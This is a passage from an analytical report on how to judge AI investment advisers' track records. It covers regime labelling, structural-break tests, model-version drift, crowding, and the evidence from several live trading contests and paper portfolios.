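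Market labels based on turning points rely on hindsight. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisers, has a "bull" period that runs from September 24, 2024 to the end of January 2026. Nobody could have known on the first day how long the rise would last. *ShiJianBench* sensibly keeps the dates fixed for every system, uses them only for diagnosis, and treats the score for the whole test period as the main result. But when a vendor advertises an AI's returns "in bull markets", investors can use that result only if they can recognize a bull market early.

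Choosing the labels after looking at the AI's results is even worse. Almost any record has a bad stretch, and the tester can usually find something unusual about the market then. Calling those months "abnormal" and leaving them out improves the record without making the AI better. Dehkordi and colleagues' search for favorable conditions, described in the previous section, shows how easily such patterns disappear in new data.

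A *Markov-switching model*, popularized by the economist James Hamilton in 1989, estimates the regime from the returns. It assumes that the market is in one of a few hidden states, each with its own average return, volatility and fixed daily chance of switching to another state. Suppose volatility is 0.8% a day in the calm state and 2.5% in the turbulent one, with average returns near zero in both. If the calm state has a 99% chance of lasting another day and the turbulent state has a 95% chance, calm spells last 100 days on average and turbulent ones 20.

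If the chance that the market was turbulent yesterday was 10%, and it falls 3% today, the model updates that chance as follows:

1. Before today's return, the chance of turbulence is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 10.4%.
2. For bell-shaped returns, a 3% fall is about 176 times as likely in the turbulent state as in the calm one.
3. The odds of turbulence rise from 0.104 / 0.896 = 0.116 to 0.116 × 176 = 20.4, which is a probability of 95%.

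The software usually offers these probabilities in a *filtered* version, which uses returns up to the day in question, and a *smoothed* version, which also uses later returns. Smoothed probabilities look cleaner on a chart but contain hindsight. Filtered probabilities also contain hindsight if the tester estimated the volatilities and switching chances from the whole record. A forward record should use filtered probabilities, with those estimates fixed before the first pick.

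### Testing for a break

A *structural break* is a lasting change in a relationship, such as a portfolio's alpha or beta. If the tester has a date in mind before seeing the returns, for example the day of a model update, the simplest test compares the alphas on either side:

*t = (alpha after − alpha before) / √(standard error before² + standard error after²)*

The Chow test, a standard method, checks jointly whether alpha, beta and the style exposures changed at a date chosen in advance. If the tester instead tries every possible date and keeps the one with the largest change, that change is more likely to look significant by chance, so the threshold must be higher. Searching the middle 70% of a record for a change in alpha raises the required *t* from 1.96 to about 3.

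These tests rarely detect a change in alpha. With an alpha volatility of 8%, a test that splits a four-year record in the middle has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the change is about 22 percentage points a year. A test that finds no break is therefore weak evidence that the AI's skill has stayed the same.

Changes in beta are much easier to detect, because each day's market move gives some information about beta. If an AI's beta rises from 1.0 to 1.3, about three months of daily data will usually show it clearly. A tester can quickly see that an AI has started taking more risk, even though it may take decades to find out whether its picks have become worse.

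### FINSABER: two decades and more than 100 stocks

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether published AI strategies worked over a much longer period. They built FINSABER, a backtesting system with US prices, news and company filings, and used it to test two trading agents, FinMem and FinAgent. Each agent trades one stock at a time and decides daily whether to buy, sell or hold it.

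Li and colleagues began with the stocks and dates from earlier reports of success, October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem had reportedly gained 61.8% on Tesla and 23.3% on Microsoft. When they ran it with GPT-4o-mini, it gained 19.9% on Tesla and lost 7.1% on Microsoft. With the larger GPT-4o, it gained 5.3% and 12.8%. Holding the shares would have lost 20.5% on Tesla and gained 21.2% on Microsoft, so with both models FinMem did better than holding on Tesla and worse on Microsoft.

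The results were also sensitive to the end date. In a test that ran two months longer, FinMem lost 22.0% on Microsoft. But that figure comes from another team's run, so the setup may explain some of the difference.

Li and colleagues then extended the test to 2004 through 2023, or as much of that period as each stock's data allowed. The AI strategies clearly led in yearly return only on Tesla, where FinMem earned 42.2%, FinAgent 38.6% and buy-and-hold 37.8%. On Netflix, buy-and-hold earned 23.9%, FinAgent 22.5% and FinMem 12.6%.

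Tesla and Netflix are famous winners that a tester in 2004 would have been unlikely to choose. For a fairer test, Li and colleagues chose new stocks each year from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including some that later left the stock exchange. Each of their four selection methods produced between 63 and 91 different stocks. With randomly chosen stocks, buy-and-hold had a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, FinAgent 0.09 and FinMem -0.25. With recent winners, FinAgent had the highest yearly return of any strategy, 14.0%, but its Sharpe ratio was 0.10, compared with 0.38 for buy-and-hold.

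Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha. FinAgent's alpha on recent winners was 6.6% a year, but the p-value was 0.35. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents may be better at following existing trends than at finding new opportunities.

They also calculated average Sharpe ratios by type of year. A year counted as rising if the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, falling if it lost at least 20%, and sideways otherwise.

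| Strategy | Rising years | Falling years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | -0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | -0.38 |
| FinMem | -0.19 | -0.97 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The evidence for falling markets is limited, because 2008 is the only year in the test that meets the 20% threshold for a falling market. The index lost 19.4% in 2022, so that year counts as sideways. 2020 also counts as sideways, although the index fell by about a third in a few weeks before ending the year higher.

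The treatment of cash may also make the agents look worse. In the paper's formulas, cash earns nothing, but the Sharpe ratio subtracts a 3% risk-free rate, which penalizes a strategy for holding cash. This can't be the whole explanation, because a few simple trading rules had positive Sharpe ratios in all three types of year under the same formulas.

Much of the test period is probably in the models' training data. Li and colleagues argue that this overlap could only have helped the agents, although Glasserman and Lin's results suggest that a model's knowledge sometimes hurts. FINSABER is strong evidence that FinMem's and FinAgent's early results don't generalize, but it is weaker evidence about agents built on the much stronger models of late 2026.

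The newer models in Wang's replay had a similar weakness. Wang found that a rule to keep 30% or 50% of the portfolio in cash helped in 2022 and hurt in the 2020 rebound. By contrast, *FinEvo* (2026) reports that language-model agents ranked higher than other strategies in both rising and falling markets. But its agents traded in a simulated market, so this is weaker evidence about real stocks.

### When others adopt the same signal

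A strategy can also stop working because other investors have started using it. The stock predictors that McLean and Pontiff studied, for example, lost more than half of their returns after publication. News strategies based on language models may be losing their returns in the same way.

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, had GPT-4 rate headlines about 4,123 US stocks, all from after its training cutoff. A simulated portfolio bought stocks after good overnight news, bet against them after bad news, and held each position for a day. It earned an average of 34 basis points a day before costs, but its Sharpe ratio fell steadily:

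| Period | Yearly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

The ratio for the whole period was 2.97, more than twice what the strategy achieved in its last five months.

Lopez-Lira and Tang describe the decline as suggestive evidence that AI adoption made prices react faster, and say changing market conditions could also have contributed. The timing only partly fits the AI explanation, because the largest drop was from late 2021 to 2022 and ChatGPT didn't launch until November 2022. Part of the drop may also be luck, since the first figure covers only three months and has a standard error of about 2.

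*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) offers a theory of how this might happen, in which a signal loses value at a natural rate plus an extra rate that rises with the share of investors using AI and the similarity of their signals. If the natural rate is 0.5 a year, the signal loses half its value in ln(2) / 0.5 = 1.4 years. If AI adoption adds another 1.5 a year, the signal loses half its value in about four months.

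Giving recent results more weight is one response to decay, but it limits how much evidence the record can contain. If a result's weight halves with each year of age, even a 50-year record counts as only about 2.9 years of data.

### Crowding

*Crowding* happens when many investors hold the same positions. Their buying can push prices up at first, which improves their records, but if they all sell together, the losses can be sudden. A record from the early period won't include those losses.

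Users of different AI models may still hold similar positions. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and true value. The remainders were more strongly correlated between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same vendor made no significant difference. Averaging ever more models would have cut the variance of the remainder only from 0.021 to 0.010.

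Agreement among AI traders can sometimes make prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which AI traders saw an estimate of a stock's true value. Adding more AI traders brought the price closer to the true value. But when they all read the same false commentary about the estimate, pricing errors in an all-AI market were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

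A better model can also lose its advantage when too many people use it. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, studied a game in which players choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. They derived the share of players using the better model at which its advantage disappears:

*share = 2e / (2e + 2q − 1)*

Here *q* is the chance that the better model identifies the side the other players favor and chooses the opposite. The other players choose their favored side with probability 0.5 + *e*. If *e* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.8, the advantage disappears when 25% of players use the better model.

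In a pilot game with 11 players, one copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro had a small and uncertain advantage over copies of the weaker Flash-Lite. Two or three copies had no advantage, and six did worse than the weaker model. A real market differs from the game because joining the crowd early can be profitable, but the game shows why a record from a time when few people used a model may not predict its returns once many do.

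It is unclear how much AI trading has crowded real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes mixed evidence from experiments, including a Federal Reserve study in which AI agents followed one another less than people did. None of the studies it reviews measured crowding in live AI trading. Sury cites the summer of 2025 as an example of crowding among computer-driven funds in general. Funds that bet both for and against shares fell by about 4% in under two months, while the broad market gained 8%. Because the example isn't specific to language models, it isn't evidence that they were responsible.

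### What exactly earned the record?

A record belongs to the whole system that produced it, including the model's weights (its trained parameters), the prompt and settings, the tools and data, and the rules that turn answers into trades. Barton and colleagues, who ran two large fleets of trading agents, describe prompt templates, user settings and order handling as what varies at that scale.

Seemingly minor changes to a system can affect its picks. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside the Trading Loop* that shorter report formats made their AI analysts' output easier for software to read but could also change the recommendations. Their paper-trading account returned 34.5% between March and August 2026, but it ran on fixed fallback rules during that time, so the return is not evidence about the version with AI analysts.

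Changing only the model matters too. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) measured how far the recommended share in stocks moved when one answer about a client's risk tolerance changed. It moved by an average of 10.5 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 16.3 with Mistral Large 4.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used a fixed, dated version of GPT-4o. An effect that was strong in May 2026 was absent from all eight repeat runs in June. The paper gives an unannounced update as the only plausible explanation, though this is a single case. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months and found that an update in November 2024 sharply changed the accuracy of a model's predictions within a day.

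To catch such changes, a tester can ask the model the same set of old questions every week and compare the answers. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) recommends such periodic checks, along with using a fixed model version and saving every prompt and output. The comparison should allow for ordinary randomness. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), for example, a piece of software passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. The paper suggests that the model may have been changed without notice, but a single failure could also be chance.

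### Keeping a record going when the model changes

Vendors replace models much faster than a tester can prove a modest edge. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a version of Claude Sonnet 5 dated June 30, 2026, and by October *Same Person, Different Advice* was using Sonnet 5.5. If a new model came out every four months, the 31-year test calculated earlier for an information ratio of 0.5 would span more than 90 models.

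One option is to **freeze an open-weight model**, which the tester can download and run indefinitely. No vendor can change or withdraw that copy, so all the results come from the same weights. But the model's knowledge becomes dated and other investors will be using better models, so a ten-year record may be convincing evidence about a system that investors no longer want to use. The tester also has to keep the prompt, software and data sources the same, but a news provider may close or change its coverage.

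Another option is to **run the old and new versions side by side** on the same days. As when comparing two prompts, the tester can learn within weeks whether the new version picks different stocks, trades more or takes more risk. If nearly all the picks are the same, the old record is still relevant.

A difference in alpha takes much longer to detect. If each version's alpha has a volatility of 8% and the two have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference after six months is about 5 points a year. The difference would have to be at least 14 points a year for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The old version may also become unavailable before the comparison is finished.

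The tester can also **treat the updating process as the system being tested**. For example, the plan might be to switch to the vendor's newest main model on the first Monday after its release and keep the prompt unchanged. The record can then continue through any number of updates. This approach also matches what most chatbot users experience, since the model behind the product changes without their doing anything. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk's ten-month test of chatbots was close to this, because the model versions changed during it.

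The rule has to leave the tester no room for choice. If the tester can skip an update that looks bad, or rewrite the prompt each time, the record partly reflects the tester's judgment. The result is also an average over all the versions, so ten good years could hide the poor performance of a model used only in the latest few months.

Finally, the tester can **pool the versions under a stated assumption**. Suppose three versions ran for a year each and had alphas of 6%, 1% and 5%, all with a standard error of 8 points. The average is 4%, and if the tester assumes that all three have the same true alpha, the standard error falls to 8 / √3 = 4.6 points.

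If their true alphas instead vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of the average is √((8² + 4²) / 3) = 5.2. The standard error for predicting the next version's alpha is √(5.2² + 4²) = 6.5, so the 95% range runs from about -9% to 17%. Pooling uses all the evidence, but three years of noisy returns are too few to tell which assumption is right. The tester should state the assumption and the versions to include before seeing the results, because someone who chooses afterwards can leave out the versions that did badly.

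The best choice depends on what the investor will use. If the product always runs on the latest model, I would mainly test the updating process and run the old and new versions side by side for as long as both are available. If the product promises one fixed model, only that model's results should count as its record.

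## What have live records of AI picks shown so far?

The live records in this section cover three weeks to ten months, which is too short to detect an alpha of a few percent a year. Most show no edge, but one shows an edge so large that it deserves a close look.

### Twenty stocks out of a thousand

The strongest evidence that AI can pick stocks comes from Chen and Pu. Their chatbot's nightly scores, described earlier, covered the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, from April 2025 to January 2026. They always used the newest version of an unnamed leading US model. A simulated portfolio of each day's top 20 stocks, weighted by market value, gained about 50% over nine months, while the index gained about 26%. After adjusting for the market and five investment styles, they report an alpha of 18.4 basis points a day, or about 46% a year, with a *t* of 2.46.

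The chatbot made about 155,000 predictions, but the portfolio test uses only 158 daily returns. The 95% interval around the alpha runs from about 4 to 33 basis points a day, or 9% to 83% a year.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The text gives an alpha of 18.4 basis points and a Sharpe ratio of 2.43, but the tables give 33.4 basis points (*t* = 2.96) and 3.23. The average daily return in the tables would compound to roughly 80% over the period, not 50%. Chen and Pu label the draft preliminary, so the text and tables may come from different versions of the calculation. The alpha is significant in both, so the discrepancy affects the size of the result more than its direction.

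A few giant technology companies probably produced much of the return. Broadcom was in the portfolio on 63% of days, Nvidia on 61% and Microsoft on 54%, and weighting by market value put far more money into these than into the smaller picks. The regression adjusts for a lean toward growth stocks, but not for one toward a narrower group, such as companies that supply the AI industry. If that group happened to do well in these nine months, part of its return would count as alpha.

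The estimated beta of about 0.3 is also suspiciously low for a portfolio whose most frequent holdings were Broadcom, Nvidia and Microsoft, though Chen and Pu describe it as defensive. A timing mismatch could explain the estimate. The portfolio's return for Tuesday runs from Tuesday's opening to Wednesday's opening, but standard factor returns for Tuesday run from Monday's close to Tuesday's close. If Chen and Pu used the standard factors, the two series overlap only during Tuesday's trading hours, and the regression would miss much of the overnight movement.

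Underestimating beta inflates alpha when the market rises. The index beat T-bills by about 13 basis points a day over the period. If the true beta was 1.2 instead of 0.3, the alpha would be about 12 basis points a day lower, a reduction of roughly two-thirds from the figure in the text. Matching the hours of the two series would settle the question, as would comparing the picks with random portfolios of large technology companies.

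The result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of 20 stocks. According to the text, the top 10 had an alpha of 18.8 basis points a day, the top 50 had 15.8 and the top 100 had 11.8, all significant. Portfolios based on the chatbot's one-week and one-month scores also had significant alphas. But these results are not independent, because the portfolios share many stocks and the one-day and one-week scores have a correlation of 0.97.

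Chen and Pu conclude that the chatbot can find winners but not losers. They suggest this is because good news tends to be clear, while companies play down bad news and social media users urge one another to buy after a fall. The evidence for this difference is weak. The 20 lowest-ranked stocks did do worse than expected, with an alpha of -12.9 basis points a day (*t* = -1.02), but the standard error is so large that the test would probably have missed even a strong ability to spot losers. The one-week scores fit the theory better, since the lowest-ranked stocks on that measure had a slightly positive alpha.

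The 46% alpha is a good reason to continue the test, but a poor estimate of future alpha. Suppose an investor believed beforehand that the true alphas of such systems average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points a year. The standard error here is about 19 points a year, so the same calculation as for the best of 100 portfolios gives an expected alpha of 46% × 5² / (5² + 19²) = 3%. An investor who thinks large alphas are more common would expect more.

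If the true alpha is 18.4 basis points a day, ten more months of live data would have about an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant alpha on their own. Chen and Pu say they keep updating their results online, and the results from after January 2026 are the ones that can confirm or refute the paper.

### Four chatbots and 35 Spanish companies

The other encouraging result comes from the monthly test of IBEX 35 companies by Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, described earlier, which Spain's securities regulator published. The four chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity, and the study compared three ways of asking:

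| Method | Average return above the index, per month | Average *t* | Forward test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.35% | 0.18 | Yes |
| Detailed scoring formula | 2.24% | 2.16 | Yes |
| Formula, with people correcting the answers | 3.04% | 2.45 | Not strictly |

The simple question, which is closest to what most people would ask a chatbot, produced nothing measurable. The corrected answers did best, but that result is weaker evidence than the other two because the corrections were made late.

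The detailed formula gave valuation and growth 20% of the score each, and gave 15% each to financial health, price trends, the sector's outlook, and news and analysts' opinions. All four chatbots beat the index when told to use it. Gemini beat it by 2.8% a month and Perplexity by 2.3%, and Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk report both results as significant at the 1% level.

With only ten monthly returns, however, a *t*-statistic has to reach 2.26 for significance at the 5% level and 3.25 at the 1% level, compared with 1.96 and 2.58 in a long record. Gemini's 2.89 and Perplexity's 3.13 are therefore significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. Neither would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the eight combinations of chatbot and prompt in the two forward tests, although that correction is too strict for similar portfolios.

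The larger uncertainty is how much the AI contributed to the return. Cheap shares, strong finances and rising prices are standard criteria in stock-picking formulas, and Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk chose the weights themselves. A spreadsheet with the same formula and accurate data might have done as well or better, since the chatbots made many arithmetic mistakes. Running that spreadsheet alongside the chatbots would show what the AI added. The index is also an awkward benchmark here, because a portfolio that bets against as many stocks as it buys has little market exposure. Subtracting the index's return makes such a portfolio look worse in a rising month and better in a falling one.

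With the detailed formula, the chatbots correctly predicted whether a stock would beat the index 57.9% of the time on average, but ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 34% in its worst month to 71% in its best.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk also find that results improved in the second half of the test, and they suggest that newer model versions were the reason. For example, DeepSeek's average excess return rose from 0.64% to 3.2% a month. But for portfolios this volatile, the difference between two five-month averages has a standard error of about 3 or 4 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the improvement.

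The best of the study's 21 combinations, Perplexity with human corrections and companies' official filings attached, gained 40.2% above the index over ten months. Across the chatbots, adding the filings raised the average monthly excess return from 0.4% to 1.0% for the simple question, but lowered it from 2.2% to 1.7% for the formula and from 3.0% to 2.0% for the corrected answers. DeepSeek, which often failed to read long documents, accounts for much of the decline.

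### Contests between models

Most live tests have been contests in which several models trade the same assets with simulated money.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced DeepFund in *Time Travel is Cheating*. Nine models each managed $100,000 and could trade only Berkshire Hathaway's five largest holdings: Apple, American Express, Bank of America, Coca-Cola and Chevron. The test ran for 24 trading days, from March 17 to April 17, 2025, which included the market's fall after the US government announced new tariffs.

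Of the nine models, only Grok 3 mini made money, gaining 1.1%. The others lost between 1.9% and 8.1%, and Li and colleagues emphasize how hard live trading was for the models. But seven of the nine did better than the S&P 500, which lost 6.9%.

Neither reading is right, because the models held different amounts of stock, with betas from 0.35 to 0.94. Grok's beta of 0.42 implied a loss of about 2.9% from market exposure alone, and Grok did 4.0 points better. Qwen2.5-Max did 3.4 points worse than its beta implied. On average, the nine models did 0.5 points worse than their betas implied, which is close to zero. Eight of the nine also trailed the buy-and-hold return that the study gives for each model.

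Grok's lead doesn't show skill either. Li and colleagues analyze the Apple trades in detail, and the price moved in the right direction after 12 of Grok's 21. Coin flips would do at least as well about a third of the time.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) was a larger test that ran 21 models for 50 days. Each model received current prices, news and a record of its own holdings, then divided its portfolio between cash and 15 US stocks and funds. In a second test, the models bet on ten questions on the prediction market Polymarket, such as whether the US would enter a recession in 2025.

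The study's main finding is that models with high scores on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, did not necessarily earn higher returns. Fifty days is too short to establish this, though it may be correct. With 21 models, the rank correlation between LMArena scores and returns has to exceed about 0.43 to be statistically significant. Luck dominates returns over such a short period, so the measured correlation would probably be low even if better chatbots were better investors. If none of the 21 models had any skill and their results were independent, the best would still have an annualized information ratio of about 4 after 50 trading days.

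For Agent Market Arena, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) combined four agent designs, meaning the software around the model, with five models. In *When Agents Trade*, they describe how these agents traded Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ether once a day for two months. They conclude that the agent's design affected results more than the choice of model did.

The figures for one design, InvestorAgent, show that the model could matter a great deal too:

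| Method | Tesla | BioMarin | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | +46.9% | -6.9% | +0.7% |
| InvestorAgent with GPT-4.1 | +40.8% | +3.8% | -3.3% |
| InvestorAgent with GPT-4o | +33.0% | -5.3% | -1.2% |
| InvestorAgent with Gemini 2.0 Flash | +10.6% | -13.9% | -2.8% |

Changing only the model moved the return on Tesla by 30 percentage points. These differences may still be luck, since all three agents traded the same few assets over the same two months. Qian and colleagues highlight the GPT-4.1 version's Sharpe ratio of 6.47 on Tesla, compared with 6.00 for holding the shares. But that version returned 6 percentage points less than holding the shares did, and a yearly Sharpe ratio estimated from two months of data has a standard error of about 2.4.

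The paper describes "hold" as keeping the current position, but its return formula assigns every "hold" day a return of zero. An agent that bought Tesla and then chose "hold" for a week would get no credit for any gain that week. The contest also leaves out transaction costs, according to AI Street's *Benchmarking AI Agents in Live Markets*.

*AI-Trader*, by Fan, Yang and colleagues, extended the method to more markets by having agents trade US stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies. According to *FundaPod* (2026), a paper on AI investment research, the results show that agents with strong general ability don't necessarily trade well. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a contest that began on November 19, 2025, in which agents traded US shares hourly with $10,000 each in simulated money.

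HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes a contest in live currency markets among ten families of models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen. Currencies are a useful addition because they don't tend to rise over the long run as stocks do, so a model can't do well just by staying invested. But currencies have no obvious equivalent of an index fund to compare the results with.

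### One system for five months

A contest gives little information about why any one portfolio won or lost. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* follows a single system, STEWARD, in much more detail. STEWARD's paper-trading account returned 5.0% over 102 trading days in 2026, while an S&P 500 fund returned 12.4%.

STEWARD took much less risk than the fund, and the answer to whether it did well depends on how you adjust for that:

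| Portfolio | Return |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | +12.4% |
| 56% in the fund, the rest in T-bills (STEWARD's average share in stocks) | +7.5% |
| STEWARD | +5.0% |
| 16% in the fund, the rest in T-bills (STEWARD's beta) | +3.2% |

STEWARD trailed a portfolio with the same amount in stocks but beat one with the same beta. The results differ because its holdings moved surprisingly little with the market. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* reports an annualized alpha of 8.2% but rightly does not claim skill, because the record is too short. The standard error is about 14 percentage points, so the *t*-statistic is only about 0.6.

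The system's low exposure helped once. Between June 22 and July 29, a fund of semiconductor stocks fell 24.6% and the S&P 500 fund fell 2.0%, while STEWARD lost 0.3%. It had sold its semiconductor stocks in May and recorded its reasons at the time. This is a clear example of an AI system avoiding a loss, but it was one decision about one sector, and selling in May also meant missing any gains before the fall.

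The agents' separate forecasts give more evidence than the portfolio. One agent produced 7,843 stock ratings from price charts. Their information coefficient was -0.004 over the next five days, 0.019 over ten and 0.031 over 20, and even the 20-day figure had a *t*-statistic of only 1.2. Another agent's ratings of the news were uncorrelated with later price moves. A third predicted whether the market would rise or fall the next day and was right in 37% of 38 calls, although the market rose on 54% of days. With only 38 calls, the results can't show that it was worse than guessing, but they don't suggest skill.

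### Live tests with real money

In Alpha Arena, the best-known contest with real money, the company nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. Barton and colleagues credit the contest with popularizing the subject, but point out that it publishes profits and losses without the data needed to explain them.

Luck alone can produce wide gaps in such contests, as the earlier example of ten unskilled models showed, and borrowed money makes them wider. If six unskilled accounts have independent results and a volatility of 100% a year each, the best will on average finish about 60 percentage points ahead of the worst after three weeks. A large loss in one account may show that the model took too much risk, but it is weak evidence that the model forecasts worse than the others.

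Barton and colleagues, of the DX Research Group, ran far more accounts. In their first fleet, members of the public put real money into 3,505 accounts, each traded by an agent built on the same Qwen model. For 21 days in February and March 2026, the agents traded 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that people buy mostly as jokes or gambles.

Only 16% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account ended with about half of its money. Owners withdrew 92% of all the money they had deposited, so the larger accounts probably did better or their owners left early. Each trade cost 2.3%, so a coin had to rise by almost 5% before an agent could sell it without a loss, and the organizers periodically eliminated the weakest coin. These harsh conditions make the losses weak evidence of how the same agents would do with shares.

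The thousands of accounts also amounted to far fewer independent tests. On March 1, for example, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same coin within an hour. The fleet is good evidence about how such agents behave, but its returns come from one model in one unusual market over three weeks.

The second fleet traded about 100 cryptocurrency and other contracts on Hyperliquid from June 8 to August 15, 2026. Users created between 500 and 599 agents, depending on the counting method. Most had $10,000 in simulated money, and only a few accounts used real money.

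The agents had lost $217,000 by July 26. Without fees they would still have lost $148,000, so fees explain only about a third of the loss. Poor risk control explains much more. The agents typically borrowed enough to hold positions worth five times the money behind them, regardless of how volatile the asset was. Of 6,400 closed positions, the exchange forced 205 to close because losses had nearly used up the money behind them. Those 205 accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing trades.

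Barton and colleagues also compared the agents with ordinary Hyperliquid users. Over four days in August, 41% of the agents' 353 trades made money, compared with 50% of the users' 16,009 trades. Even with this many trades, the 9-point gap could be chance. Barton and colleagues warn that treating trades as independent makes intervals about 2.5 times too narrow, and correcting for this raises the standard error of the agents' 41% to about 6.5 points.

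The gap between accounts was larger, with only 15% of active agents making money over a week, compared with 53% of users. However, 78% of the agents' trades were bets on rising prices, compared with about 60% of the users', so a single bad week for the market could have caused much of the difference. The comparison group also included only users with $1,000 to $100,000, which may have left out people who had already lost nearly everything.

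The search for a profitable subgroup is more informative than the comparison with users. Barton and colleagues split the agents by 8 trading styles, 6 prompt templates and 9 groups, and none had an average return reliably above zero. Agents that did well in one period were no more likely to do well in the next (rank correlation 0.018), so someone choosing from a leaderboard has little reason to pick the leader.

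### Which differences exceed noise?

The table lists the records with the clearest results. The last column refers to returns.

| Record | Length | Assets | Result | Does it exceed noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Pu | 158 trading days | Top 20 of about 1,000 US stocks | +50%; index +26% | Probably, but the beta may be wrong |
| Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, simple question | 10 months | 35 Spanish stocks, 4 chatbots | 0.35% a month above the index | No |
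| Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, scoring formula | 10 months | The same | 2.24% a month above the index | For 2 of 4 chatbots, before correcting for the number tried |
| Li and colleagues, DeepFund | 24 trading days | 5 US stocks, 9 models | -8.1% to +1.1%; index -6.9% | No |
| Yu and colleagues, LiveTradeBench | 50 days | 15 US stocks and funds, 10 betting markets, 21 models | High chat scores did not ensure high returns | No |
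| Qian and colleagues, Agent Market Arena | 2 months | 2 stocks, 2 cryptocurrencies | Best agent above: +40.8% on Tesla; holding +46.9% | No |
| *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* | 102 trading days | US stocks and funds, 1 system | +5.0%; index +12.4% | No, after adjusting for risk |
| Barton and colleagues, real money | 21 days | 12 memecoins, 3,505 accounts | 16% of accounts made a profit | The losses probably do, but fees were very high |
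| Barton and colleagues, mostly paper | 69 days | About 100 contracts, 500 to 599 agents | -$217,000 by July 26 | No group had a reliable gain |

None of these records shows that one model picks investments better than another. Barton and colleagues tested this more directly by giving three leading models the same 416 situations saved from their second fleet. The models' average shortfalls from the best available choice were practically identical, at between 263 and 264 basis points. This was a seven-day replay rather than a live test, but all three models faced the same market noise.

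Differences in behavior are much easier to detect. When Barton and colleagues repeated the same situation and required a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, while two Qwen models changed theirs in 90% to 95%. The users' settings also clearly affected how much the agents borrowed. In DeepFund, some models kept far more of their money in cash than others.

In both positive results, chatbots with web access ranked every stock on a list, and the portfolio held the top-ranked stocks. This may be a better use of AI than having it trade a handful of assets every day, and it gives a test more data. But the controlled replays give some reason for caution, because agents showed no clear skill at picking stocks in either KTD-FIN or the benchmark by Wang. Those agents couldn't search the web, so the replays don't rule out an edge that depends on finding information.

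Both positive records also ran from April 2025 to January 2026, so they are not independent tests of different markets. None of the stock records here includes a long fall in share prices. DeepFund covers a few weeks of falling prices, but its models could hold only five stocks.

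## Do paper results survive real money?

Many of the portfolios in the previous section involved no real trades. Paper portfolios usually assume that an investor can trade any amount at the recorded price. This assumption matters little for someone who invests $1,000 a month in large companies, but it can make a losing strategy look profitable if the strategy trades every day or buys small companies.

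### What a paper account leaves out

The *bid-ask spread* is the gap between the highest price buyers offer and the lowest price sellers will accept. If these are $19.99 and $20.01, a paper account may record a purchase at $20.00. A real buyer who wants the shares immediately pays $20.01, which is 5 basis points more. Selling immediately costs another 5 basis points. For low-priced stocks, the spread can be as high as 20% of the price, according to NYU Stern's *Portfolio Execution*.

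Delay also costs followers money. A log that uses Tuesday's opening price reflects what a follower would have paid if their order was waiting at the opening, but not what someone who reads the pick at lunchtime would pay, and by then much of the gain may be gone.

A *limit order* to buy, which sets the most an investor will pay for a stock, may never fill, and it is most likely to fill when the price is falling. Suppose an AI recommends two stocks that trade at $50, and an investor places a limit order at $50 for one share of each. One stock jumps to $53 before anyone sells at $50, so that order doesn't fill. The other falls to $47, and its order fills on the way down. The paper portfolio, which counts both purchases, breaks even, but the real account loses $3.

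To bet against a stock, an investor has to borrow the shares, sell them and buy them back later. The lender charges a fee, which is usually small for large companies but can exceed 20% a year for shares many people want to bet against. Sometimes nobody will lend the shares. Both problems matter for strategies that bet against many companies, like Lopez-Lira and Tang's.

Taxes depend on the investor, so paper records nearly always leave them out. Many countries tax short-term gains more heavily than long-term ones, and Research Affiliates' *Is Your Alpha Big Enough to Cover Its Taxes* warns against realizing gains too quickly. US investors who sell a stock at a loss also can't deduct the loss right away if they buy the stock back within about a month. An AI that trades the same few stocks every week will often buy back too soon to deduct its losses right away. Investors who follow the picks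 through a fund also pay its yearly fee.

### Ten basis points a day

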